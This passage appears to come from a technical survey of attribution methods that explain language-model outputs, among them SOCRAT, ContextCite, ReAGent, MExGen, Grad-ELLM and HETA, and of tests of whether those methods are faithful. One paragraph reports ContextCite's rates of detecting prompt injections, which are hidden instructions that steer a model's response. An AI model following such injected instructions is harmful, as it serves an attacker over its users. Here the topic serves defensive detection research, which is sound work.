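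Grouping "dog" with "chien" and "black" with "noir" cuts links with a total weight of 0.5, while the opposite grouping would cut 5.5. SOCRAT also accounts for uncertainty in the link weights, by minimising the weight it would cut if a limited number of links were as strong as their intervals permit. It presents the most self-contained groups first, which are those with the weakest links to the rest.

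Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tested whether SOCRAT finds known links by using it to explain a pronunciation dictionary of about 130,000 English words, which lists "vowels" as the sound sequence V AW1 AH0 L Z. For variations of each word, they used other dictionary words at most two edits away instead of using the autoencoder. They then compared SOCRAT's groups with their own hand-made labels of which letters corresponded to which sounds in 100 words. SOCRAT's error rate was only about ten percentage points above that of a specialised alignment program trained on the whole dictionary, a good result for a method that used only words similar to the one it was explaining. But the dictionary looks up whole words, so the labels describe English spelling rather than how the dictionary produces a pronunciation.

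Another experiment came closer to testing faithfulness. The researchers added "However" to about 6,000 English sentences with informal French translations, then trained an English-French translation network on these and a million ordinary examples. When the network translated a sentence beginning with "However", SOCRAT linked that word strongly to the informal "tu" and "peux". Removing "However" made the network switch to the formal register, which confirmed the link.

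### Greedy rationales

Other methods re-score a single token. Vafa, Deng and colleagues (2021), in *Rationales for Sequential Predictions*, look for a rationale, the smallest set of earlier tokens that would lead the model to predict the same next token:

minimise |S| such that the most likely token given only S is y_t

Checking every set would take too long, so their method, greedy rationalization, builds a set one token at a time. It starts with no tokens, tries adding each earlier token in turn, and keeps the one that makes y_t most probable. It repeats this until y_t is the model's top prediction. In one illustration, the prediction is "bark" and the rationale so far is "dogs". Adding "hungry" raises the probability of "bark" to 0.13 and adding "loud" raises it to 0.41, so the method adds "loud" to the rationale.

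For a context of 100 tokens and a rationale of seven, this takes 100 + 99 + ... + 94 = 679 runs, though each run processes at most seven tokens. Like an anchor, a rationale is a sufficient set of tokens, so it can leave out redundant evidence. It also doesn't include scores.

A model trained on complete texts may behave strangely when it is given only scattered words. If GPT-2 is given only the word "the", in a position other than the first, its top prediction for the next word is another "the". Vafa and colleagues therefore fine-tune the model on texts with randomly missing words. They report that this doesn't harm its predictions on complete texts. However, the rationales then explain the fine-tuned model rather than the original.

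They tested the method with prompts such as one that mentions landing in Japan and later asks for the capital. A sentence in between, about a dream, had nothing to do with the answer. They used only prompts for which GPT-2 gave the same answer with and without this distractor. For comparison, they turned other methods' maps into rationales by adding tokens from the highest score down until the prediction matched:

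| Method | Average tokens in the rationale | Rationales without distractor words |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 7.1 | 43% |
| Attention weights, all layers | 14.5 | 2% |
| Attention weights, last layer | 16.7 | 13% |
| Gradient norm | 22.5 | 6% |
| Integrated gradients | 28.1 | 0% |

In 40 cases where the researchers searched for the shortest possible rationale, the greedy method's rationales were on average 1.2 times as long. The comparison favours the greedy method because only that method is designed to reach the stopping point quickly. Even so, more than half its rationales contained a word from the distractor, which the model didn't need for its answer.

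For 107 story passages, the researchers also collected rationales from people. One person ranked the words by how much they revealed about the last word, and another saw them one at a time until they guessed it. Greedy rationales matched these best, with an F1 score of 0.35 versus 0.28 for attention weights over all layers. Attention weights matched better over the first five tokens, but they scored lower overall because they needed many more tokens to reach the model's prediction.

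### ReAGent

*ReAGent* (2024) replaces important tokens with words predicted by RoBERTa, a language model trained to fill in missing words, and measures how the probability of the next token changes. The text stays fluent, so the model being explained needs no fine-tuning. The paper reports that ReAGent was consistently more faithful than other common methods on six models from two families.

It also compares three kinds of replacement. The last two columns are measures of whether the important tokens are sufficient for the prediction and whether removing them damages it, and higher is better for both:

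| Model and replacement | Average steps | Sufficiency | Damage when removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 354M, RoBERTa's words | 244 | 2.36 | 2.27 |
| GPT-2 354M, random words | 4,041 | 1.95 | 5.58 |
| GPT-2 354M, same part of speech | 2,154 | 1.35 | 2.03 |
| GPT-2 1.5B, RoBERTa's words | 239 | 1.22 | 5.11 |
| GPT-2 1.5B, random words | 4,379 | 1.34 | 8.17 |
| GPT-2 1.5B, same part of speech | 2,434 | 0.04 | 3.42 |

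Replacement words from RoBERTa made the method much faster, but random words did better on three of the four comparisons of quality. The results therefore support fluent replacements more as a way to save computation than as a way to get faithful scores. Fluent replacements can also carry the same information as the original. If RoBERTa replaces "superb" with "excellent", the prediction won't change much, even if the model relied heavily on "superb".

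### MExGen

Testing every word takes a lot of computation when the prompt contains a whole news article. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) introduced MExGen to explain summaries and answers based on long texts. MExGen uses a function called a scalarizer to turn each output into a number. The scalarizer is separate from the attribution method, so MExGen works with or without access to the model's probabilities. If the probabilities are available, the scalarizer can re-score the original response by averaging the log-probabilities of its tokens. If only text is available, the model generates a new response and the scalarizer compares it with the original. For instance, it can measure the similarity of the two texts' embeddings, match their tokens by embedding (BERTScore), or use another model to predict whether one text implies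 the other.

To reduce the number of model runs, MExGen first scores large parts of the input, such as sentences. It then splits only the highest-scoring ones into phrases or words and repeats the attribution. Suppose an article has 40 sentences of 20 words each, and MExGen splits the top three into words. The second round scores the other 37 sentences and the 60 words, which makes 97 parts. With ten runs per part, the two rounds take 400 + 970 = 1,370 runs, compared with 8,000 for scoring all 800 words directly.

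The number of runs grows linearly with the number of parts. MExGen achieves this with one of three attribution methods:

- Leave-one-out removes each part once, as occlusion does.
- C-LIME fits a linear function as LIME does, but uses about five or ten runs per part and removes only a few parts at a time.
- L-SHAP computes a local version of Shapley values, removing only a few parts close to the one it is scoring.

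These shortcuts can cause MExGen to miss evidence that the input repeats. If an article states a fact in four sentences and no run removes more than three parts, at least one copy always remains. All four sentences may then get low scores in the first round, in which case MExGen never scores the smaller parts within them.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues removed the highest-scored parts, up to 20% of the tokens, and measured the area under the curve of the resulting change. A larger area is better. They compared MExGen with PartitionSHAP, an existing method from the SHAP software that groups neighbouring tokens. These are four of the eight combinations they tested:

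| Task and model | C-LIME | L-SHAP | Leave-one-out | PartitionSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence news summaries, DistilBART | 13.6 | 13.8 | 13.1 | 9.4 |
| Longer news summaries, Llama-3-8B | 26.4 | 26.3 | 26.1 | 22.1 |
| Longer news summaries, Flan-UL2 | 32.1 | 32.0 | 32.1 | 33.2 |
| Questions about a paragraph, Llama-3-8B | 56.4 | 57.0 | 54.9 | 38.5 |

PartitionSHAP performed best only on the combination in the third row. Leave-one-out did almost as well as the more elaborate methods, so either these texts contained little redundant evidence or the test didn't detect it.

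MExGen also did better than asking the model itself which parts of the input mattered. DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, ranked the parts of an article by their importance to its own summary. On one-sentence summaries, its ranking scored 10.5 and MExGen's C-LIME scored 12.7. On longer summaries, the gap was smaller, with 13.5 for DeepSeek-V3's ranking and 14.1 for C-LIME.

### Do the two routes agree?

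Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared the rankings from different scalarizers while keeping the rest of the method the same. For DistilBART's news summaries, the ranking from re-scoring had an average rank correlation of 0.43 to 0.58 with the rankings from comparing new texts, while the rankings from different text comparisons had correlations of 0.68 to 0.95 with each other. For questions about a paragraph, the ranges were 0.44 to 0.47 and 0.77 to 0.89. The choice between generating again and re-scoring therefore affected the rankings more than the choice of text comparison did.

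The re-scored maps performed well even when the researchers tested them by how much the new text changed. The researchers recommend log-probabilities where possible, and otherwise BERTScore, which gave the most similar results.

In a survey of 88 machine learning practitioners at a large technology company, 57% thought that maps based on BERTScore better explained how the model had written its summary, while 35% chose maps based on log-probabilities. The paper suggests that having access only to text may sometimes be no disadvantage. The survey is weak evidence for this, because it measures how plausible the maps seemed to participants. Participants also didn't rate C-LIME significantly higher than PartitionSHAP, although C-LIME had done much better in the removal test on the same model.

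### ContextCite

ContextCite re-scores a fixed response and summarizes the results with a linear fit. Cohen-Wang and colleagues divide the prompt's background material, the context, into sources, usually sentences. The method then works as follows:

1. Draw a random mask that keeps each source with a probability of one half, and delete the other sources.
2. Compute the probability p of the original response after the shortened context.
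3. Convert it to g = log(p / (1 − p)), because a straight line can leave the range from 0 to 1 but g has no limits.
4. Repeat this for, say, 32 masks, and fit a linear function of the masks to the values of g with the lasso.

Each source's score is its weight in the fit. All masks count equally, whereas LIME gives more weight to texts close to the original. To explain one sentence of the response, the method uses only that sentence's probability given the earlier part of the response. The same runs can be used to explain every sentence.

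For the museum's two sentences, we can use all four masks. An ordinary least-squares fit gives:

| Sentences kept | p | g | Fitted g | Fitted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.95 | 2.94 | 3.84 | 0.98 |
| A only | 0.90 | 2.20 | 1.30 | 0.79 |
| B only | 0.80 | 1.39 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| neither | 0.05 | −2.94 | −2.05 | 0.11 |

The score of A is the average g with A minus the average without it:

w_A = (2.94 + 2.20)/2 − (1.39 − 2.94)/2 = 3.35

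Similarly, w_B = 2.54 and the constant is −2.05. With the paper's penalty, the lasso lowers both scores by 0.04 here and would set any score below 0.04 to zero.

Removing A alone lowers g by only 1.56, and removing B alone lowers it by 0.75. The fit assigns both sentences larger effects because it includes the run without either. It isn't exact, and predicts a probability of 0.62 with B but not A, when the true value is 0.80. The error grows as more sentences state the same fact. If ten sentences gave the opening time, only about one random mask in a thousand would remove them all, so 32 runs would probably never show that the answer depended on them. Cohen-Wang and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest setting aside a few masks to check the fit's predictions.

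### Why 32 runs can be enough

A linear fit with 98 sources would normally need at least 98 runs, but in one of the paper's examples 32 were enough. The lasso can work with fewer runs because most sources have no effect on a given sentence. If k of d sources matter, the number of runs needed grows roughly in proportion to k × log(d), so going from 100 sources to 1,000 takes about one and a half times as many runs if k stays the same.

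Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, using the small models Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. They removed the one, three or five highest-scoring sources and measured how much the response's log-probability fell. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, attention weights, gradient norms and text similarity. Leave-one-out is by definition the best method when only one source is removed, but it needs one run per source, which averaged 166 runs on a dataset of questions about Wikipedia articles. ContextCite's scores also predicted well how the probability would change when random groups of sources were removed. The predictions were less accurate when the sources were single words, perhaps because more words than sentences matter or because words depend more on each other.

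The method can also find prompt injections, instructions that an attacker hides in a document to control the response. For one type of attack on Llama-3-8B, the injected text had the highest score in 90 of the 91 successful cases. On Phi-3-mini, this happened for 90% of 20 handwritten attacks and 85% of 22 computer-generated ones. The paper's overall figure of more than 95% therefore depends on the Llama-3-8B set, the largest of the three.

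In one example, Phi-3-mini refused to summarize an article about a town, and ContextCite attributed the refusal to a sentence about a protester who had set himself on fire, rather than to the injected text. This attribution looked like a failure but may well have been right, since the model refused even without the injection.

### Reading a low score

The context can support a statement even when its scores are low. When Llama-3-8B answered that the Australian politician Robert Askin had represented the Liberal Party, no sentence of the article scored above 0.04. In a news summary by the same model, the top source for one sentence scored 34.3. Part of the gap comes from length, because a longer generated sentence has more tokens that can lose probability.

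The model may also have learned Askin's party in training, in which case it could answer without the article. Or the article may mention the party so often that removing half the sentences made no difference. The scores can't distinguish these explanations, but running the model once more without the article would. If the answer stayed just as probable, the model had learned the party in training.

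Removing a source can also change the meaning of the remaining text. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the second sentence, "he" refers to John. The second sentence could then get credit for a statement about Charlie's visits to San Francisco, although only the third sentence mentions the visits.

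### Cheaper approximations

The researchers estimate that explaining a response with 32 runs takes 32 times as much computation as generating it, although the runs can take place in parallel. *AttriBoT* (2024) instead tries to reduce the computation needed for leave-one-out. It can score groups of sources before individual ones, or use a smaller model as a stand-in for the one it explains. These techniques offered better combinations of speed and accuracy than the existing methods tested in the paper, but smaller stand-ins gave less faithful scores.

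*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) uses attention weights, which a model computes anyway. In the ContextCite experiments, averaging these weights worked nearly as well as ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but poorly on Phi-3-mini, so a plain average isn't reliable across models. Reading the weights also requires access to the model's internals, which most online services don't give users.

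## Tests of whether the scores are faithful in text generation

Most comparisons of attribution methods for generated text use a deletion test, which removes the highest-scored tokens and measures how the output changes. With a classifier, researchers can measure the same class score after each removal. With generated text, they also have to decide which tokens to remove, how to handle the response, and what to replace removed tokens with. These decisions can change which method ranks highest.

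### Matching the test to the map

Suppose a map explains "noir" in "Le chien est noir" but gives scores only to the English prompt. If the test also deleted French words, it would judge the map on tokens it was never allowed to score. To avoid this, the test should follow the map's Attribution Contract, as Nguyen recommends. For the contracts in the translation example, that means:

| What the map explains | Tokens that can receive scores | What the test removes | What the test measures |
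|---|---|---|---|
| "noir" | prompt and "Le chien est" | any of these | log-probability of "noir" |
| "noir" | prompt only | English words | log-probability of "noir" |
| the whole translation | prompt only | English words | log-probability of the original translation |

In the last row, the test re-scores the original translation, because letting the model translate again would measure something different. The tests of CAGE and DeltaTrace do the same. For a diffusion language model, re-scoring means running all the rounds of refinement again.

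How far the probability falls also depends on the response. If the model would have written the same response after almost any prompt, its probability can't fall far, however good the map is. Averages over different models or responses are therefore hard to compare. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2025) describes such faithfulness measures as misleading and proposes a normalized version of the area over the perturbation curve.

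### How unnatural the altered text is

Language models learn from complete text, so removing words from a prompt may change a model's output for reasons unrelated to the missing words. In *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) measured how often edited text is unusual for the model. They computed how improbable 200 original film reviews were under the model and set a threshold that only 1% of them exceeded. They then replaced the 10% to 50% of tokens that an attribution method ranked highest and counted how many of the altered reviews exceeded the threshold.

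These are the results for Gemma-2b-instruct, a small model trained to follow instructions, with three methods choosing the tokens:

| Replacement | Gradient norm | Erasure | Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| New words from a language model (Pythia-1.4B) | 1.4% | 1.6% | 1.7% |
| New words from a language model (GPT-J-6B) | 8.3% | 10.9% | 6.4% |
| Nothing, the tokens are deleted | 19.9% | 32.8% | 81.4% |
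| A "mask" token | 94.8% | 93.3% | 98.5% |
| Original text, but hidden from attention | 80.9% | 62.6% | 74.1% |

The deletion row is a problem for comparisons between methods because deleting the tokens chosen by Kernel SHAP produced unnatural text four times as often as deleting those chosen by the gradient norm. A difference in the model's response could therefore come from the unnatural text rather than from the importance of the deleted tokens.

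When the researchers fine-tuned the same model to classify reviews, no replacement produced more than 2.3% unnatural text by this measure. They conclude that fine-tuned models are less sensitive to such damage. But fine-tuning weakens a model's general knowledge of language, so the fine-tuned model may simply have become worse at recognising odd text.

### Counterfactual edits

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh therefore replaced deletion with a test that keeps the text fluent. It uses a second language model, the editor, which they trained to fill gaps in a text so that it fits a given label. The test has four steps:

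1. Make a contrastive map of why the model preferred its predicted label to the runner-up.
2. Mask the 10% of tokens with the highest scores.
3. Ask the editor to fill the gaps so that the text fits the runner-up label.
4. If the model's prediction doesn't change, mask another 10% and try again, up to 50%.

A better map should let the editor change the prediction with fewer edits. The table gives the average percentage of tokens masked, with Pythia-1.4B as the editor and 200 texts per dataset. Texts whose label never changed count as 50%.

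| Method | Fine-tuned model, reviews | Fine-tuned model, news topics | Instruct model, reviews | Instruct model, news topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 33.5 | 42.9 | 41.4 | 46.6 |
| Gradient times input | 40.5 | 43.1 | 42.9 | 45.8 |
| Erasure | 35.5 | 42.0 | 40.8 | 45.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 45.7 | 43.8 | 44.7 | 45.7 |
| Kernel SHAP | 44.1 | 44.0 | 43.6 | 46.1 |
| Random | 44.6 | 44.0 | 44.8 | 44.9 |

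The simple methods did best on reviews. For the instruct model on news topics, every method did slightly worse than random scores with this editor, and none consistently beat them across the three editors.

The poor result for integrated gradients is weaker evidence against the method than it seems. The researchers used only five points on the path, while Sundararajan and colleagues had needed 20 to 300. They also rescaled the maps of the two labels to the same length before subtracting them, so the result no longer divided up the difference between the two scores. Finally, the test is about where a change of wording would change the label, which is close to what a gradient norm measures, whereas integrated gradients measure what each word adds compared with a zero embedding.

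The methods ranked similarly under all three editors, for both versions of the model. Deletion, masking and the other crude replacements gave inconsistent rankings for the instruct model. This consistency favours the editors, but all three had the same kind of training and could share the same faults. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh acknowledge, for example, that an editor might change the label by exploiting a shortcut in the model.

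The tests covered only classification, where the model's answer is a single label. A translation or summary has no obvious second-choice output for the editor to target, so someone would have to choose an alternative first, as with the foil in a contrastive map.

### The advantage of methods that work by removal

Erasure scores a token by removing it and measuring the change in the output, and a deletion test judges that score the same way. *Grad-ELLM* (Huang and Chan, 2026) makes this point about Value Zeroing, which zeroes out one token at a time, and argues that the method should in theory be the upper limit in any deletion test that tracks the model's probability.

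The guarantee covers only the first token removed. A method that removes one word at a time gives a score of zero to redundant words such as "superb" and "delightful", and may rank them below filler words. Redundant evidence can therefore cancel the advantage that removal methods have in these tests.

Huang and Chan ran their own deletion test, counting how often the predicted label changed. They expected this measure to weaken Value Zeroing's advantage, but the method still came first with Llama-3.1-8B. It averaged 0.286 over three classification tasks, compared with 0.231 for random scores (higher is better). With Mistral-7B, plain attention weights scored higher than Value Zeroing, 0.302 to 0.283.

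The counterfactual test gives some idea of how much of the advantage comes from using the same replacement for scoring and testing. Erasure computes its scores with zeroed embeddings, but the test's editor inserts real words. Erasure fell behind the gradient norm for the fine-tuned model on reviews but stayed far ahead of random, so its scores evidently contain information that doesn't depend on how the test replaces tokens. A comparison is more convincing when the test replaces tokens differently from the methods being compared, which DeltaTrace's deletion test did not do.

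### How much text the test keeps

Ordinary deletion tests use only the order of the scores. Two other measures, Soft-NS and Soft-NC, which the ReAGent paper used, take their size into account. They scale the scores to lie between 0 and 1 and treat each as a probability. For Soft-NS, a token with a score of 0.8 keeps its embedding with a probability of 0.8 and otherwise gets a zero vector. For Soft-NC, the same token loses its embedding with a probability of 0.8. The measures compare the model's next-token probabilities before and after:

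Soft-NS = max(0, D_0 − D_keep) / D_0

Soft-NC = D_remove / D_0

D is the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. D_0 is the distance when every embedding is zero. Soft-NS is high if the tokens with high scores are enough to preserve the prediction, and Soft-NC is high if losing them changes it.

Huang and Chan found a flaw in this design. The expected number of tokens kept is the sum of the scores, so a method that gives higher scores overall keeps more text and preserves the prediction better. On long film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, random scores came second:

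| Method | Words kept on average | Soft-NS |
|---|---|---|
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 |
| Random | 80 | 0.132 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |

The corrected measures, π-Soft-NS and π-Soft-NC, raise every score to a power α, chosen so that the average score equals a target π. This doesn't change the order of the tokens. For example, the scores 0.81, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.01 add up to 1, so the test keeps one token of four on average. With α = 0.5, they become 0.9, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, and the test keeps 1.6 of the four on average, so π = 0.4. Both measures repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and take the area under the curve.

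With this correction, random scores fell to last place on π-Soft-NS for both Llama and Mistral, but they still beat several real methods on π-Soft-NC. On both measures, the methods tended to do better than random only when π was above about 0.5. Huang and Chan do not determine whether this is because the model needs most of the text to do the task at all or because the methods put their top tokens in the wrong order.

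The correction still sets embeddings to zero, so the altered text remains unnatural. It also can't raise a score of exactly zero, so a map with many zeros may be unable to reach a high target without further adjustment.

### Grad-ELLM

Huang and Chan introduced these measures together with Grad-ELLM, an attribution method for decoder-only models. These are transformers that predict each token from the tokens before it, as most chatbots do. Grad-ELLM adapts the idea of Grad-CAM. An attention layer's output o is a weighted sum of the value vectors v_i of the earlier tokens. The method takes the derivative of the next token's logit S with respect to each entry of o, and scores token i by

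H_i = max(0, Σ_c ∂S/∂o_c × λ_i × v_ic)

The sum runs over the entries c of the vectors. A token gets a high score if the layer gives it a large weight λ_i and its content increases the logit. The method then combines the maps from several layers.

Grad-ELLM gets the weights λ_i by rescaling the comparison scores to run from 0 to 1. It doesn't use the model's own attention weights because softmax tends to concentrate attention on a few tokens. For example, softmax turns comparison scores of 4, 3 and 0 into attention weights of 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01, while Grad-ELLM turns them into 1, 0.75 and 0. This brings out tokens that score close to the most attended one, but the weights no longer match those the model computed.

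Grad-ELLM is fast, taking 0.32 seconds per film review with Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 6.45 for integrated gradients and 45.2 for Value Zeroing. The evidence for its faithfulness is weaker. It had the best average π-Soft-NC over five datasets on both models, with 0.919 against 0.887 for the next-best method on one model and 0.520 against 0.517 on the other. The larger lead comes from a single dataset of yes-or-no questions. Grad-ELLM averaged 0.55 over the other four, slightly behind attention weights and Value Zeroing at 0.57. On π-Soft-NS, it wasn't among the top three methods on either model.

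Huang and Chan also chose how many layers to combine for each model and dataset, trying five settings and keeping the one that did best on the measures used in the comparison. The other methods mostly ran with default settings. Picking the best of five settings could easily account for a lead of 0.003.

A further test kept the model's attention weights fixed while altering the tokens, so that only the content of the tokens could matter. On one model, Grad-ELLM had a π-Soft-NC of 0.500, lower than six of the eight alternatives (one of the eight was random scores), although the test would be expected to suit a method that gives credit for content. The rescaled weights may explain this result, since they are not the weights through which the content reached the output.

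### HETA and interactions between tokens

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, argue that gradients are the wrong tool for language models because they treat each token's effect separately. Suppose a score is F = x1 × x2, so that it is 1 only if two words are both present. At (1, 1), both derivatives are 1, so the gradient predicts that removing both words will lower the score by 2. It actually falls by 1. The second-order Taylor expansion corrects this:

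F(x + δ) ≈ F(x) + Σ_i δ_i × ∂F/∂x_i + ½ Σ_ij δ_i × δ_j × ∂²F/∂x_i∂x_j

With δ = (−1, −1), the last term is +1, which belongs to the pair of words rather than to either word alone. The table of all second derivatives is called the Hessian.

HETA scores the influence of token i on the next token as

a_i = M_i × (β × S_i + γ × K_i)

M_i is the share of attention that reaches the prediction from token i through all the layers, weighted by the size of the value vectors. S_i measures the curvature of the log-probability, using its Hessian. K_i is the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the token. The weights β and γ both default to 0.5. All three parts are positive or zero, so the score can't distinguish a token that supports the prediction from one that counts against it.

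The full Hessian is far too large to compute, so HETA multiplies it by random vectors of plus and minus ones and averages the results. In the main text's definition, the random vector covers only token i's embedding, and HETA keeps only the result for token i. The estimate therefore includes the token's curvature with itself but leaves out its interactions with other tokens, so it would give both words in the example zero. But the appendix defines S_i over the token's entire rows of the Hessian, which would give each word 1.

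Curvature doesn't solve the problem of flat regions either. Pramanik and colleagues motivate HETA with the function max(0, x1 + x2 − 2). At (0, 0), its gradient and second derivatives are all zero, although larger inputs would raise its output. For log(1 + exp(z)), the smooth version of max(0, z), the slope and the curvature at z = −5 are both about 0.007. In such cases, HETA has to rely on K_i, which works like erasure because it removes the token outright.

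### HETA's benchmark and cost

To test whether maps find the evidence for an answer, Pramanik and colleagues built 2,000 paragraphs. Each starts with part of a story, followed by a science passage that answers a question. For example, a woman returns to her village after a storm, and then the text says that photosynthesis takes place in the leaves. The question is where photosynthesis happens, and the map explains the first token of the answer. Two language models marked the tokens needed for the answer, and the benchmark uses only the tokens that both marked. Two human experts checked 200 examples and agreed with about 93% of the marked tokens.

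The measure, DSA, is the attribution on the marked tokens minus the attribution on the story, after scaling each map to a total of 1. HETA scored 4.80 with the model GPT-J, compared with 3.60 for ReAGent and −0.34 for integrated gradients. But if a map has no negative scores and adds up to 1, as HETA's does after scaling, its DSA can't exceed 1. The published numbers must involve a step missing from the definition, so the size of the differences is hard to interpret. The science passage also comes second every time, so a method that favours recent tokens would score well.

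HETA's lead was even larger on Soft-NC. On prompts with distractor sentences, HETA scored 10.3 with GPT-J, and the next-best method scored 2.05. These comparisons don't control how much text each method removes, the flaw Huang and Chan identified. Some of the Soft-NS values are negative, which is impossible under the formula above, so the two papers' numbers aren't on the same scale.

A test inside the network provides better support. The researchers replaced each token's contribution with the one from another run and measured the effect on the answer's log-probability. The rank correlation between these effects and the scores was 0.78 for HETA, 0.49 for attention traced through the layers, and 0.41 for gradients. Without the factor M_i, HETA's correlation fell to 0.53, so much of its performance may come from following attention to the prediction rather than from the second derivatives that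 give the method its name.

The method reportedly takes 455 seconds to process 1,000 texts of 512 tokens on one graphics card. Approximating the Hessian with a smaller matrix reduces this to 330 seconds. With 2,048 tokens, the full method takes 1,230 seconds. Also splitting the text into overlapping windows reduces this to 580 seconds but slightly lowers the deletion test score, from 0.58 to 0.55. Windows can miss connections between distant parts of a text.

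These times look too short for the method as described. Computing K_i takes one run per token, or 512,000 runs for the 1,000 texts. Finishing in the reported time would require more than 1,100 runs per second. In the timings by Huang and Chan, Value Zeroing, which also alters one token at a time, took 45 seconds for a single review on a slightly larger model. HETA will probably take longer to run than the published figures suggest.

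### Completeness and useful rankings

Integrated gradients should satisfy completeness, so one could try to judge their maps without deleting anything, by checking whether the scores add up. Nguyen measured the gap over all the tokens t of an answer as

gap = Σ_t |Σ_i a_i(t) − (F_t(x) − F_t(x'))| / Σ_t |F_t(x) − F_t(x')|

where a_i(t) is the score of token i for answer token t. On the mixture-of-experts model OLMoE, the gap stayed large and erratic as long as the router could select new experts along the path. With 200 points, fixing the selection gave a smaller gap for 57 of the 60 questions.

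Steerling-8B, a diffusion language model, behaved differently. In the version trained to follow instructions, the gap fell from 27% with 128 points to 13% with 2,048, though not at every step. The model sets the order in which it fills in masked words during generation, and the attribution run repeats that order, so no selection changes along the path. This fits the idea that switching between experts causes the problem in OLMoE, but doesn't prove it, because the two models also differ in size, architecture and training data.

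Maps with a large gap could still be useful. On OLMoE, the integrated gradients ranking beat random orderings for 91% of the answer tokens in deletion tests and 78% in insertion tests. The size of the gap was only weakly correlated with how well a map did, with rank correlations of −0.26 for deletion and −0.22 for insertion.

The completeness check measures whether the scores add up to the change in the output score, and the deletion check measures how well they rank the tokens. Suppose three tokens contribute 6, 3 and 1 to an output score that rises by 10. A map with the scores 3, 1.5 and 0.5 has a gap of 50% but ranks the tokens perfectly, so it gets the best possible deletion result. A map with the scores 1, 3 and 6 is complete but ranks them backwards. Completeness matters to someone who wants to report that a sentence accounted for 40% of an output score. Someone who only wants to know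 which sentences to check first needs a direct test of the ranking.

However, beating random orderings is a weak test. Part of the result may also have little to do with content, because the start-of-text marker ranks high in many of these maps, and removing it could disrupt the model whatever the question was.

Nguyen also points out that the impossibility theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues covers only complete and linear methods, so it doesn't apply to integrated gradients on this model. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that these scores can't predict the effect of a change, but that is no reason to think they can.
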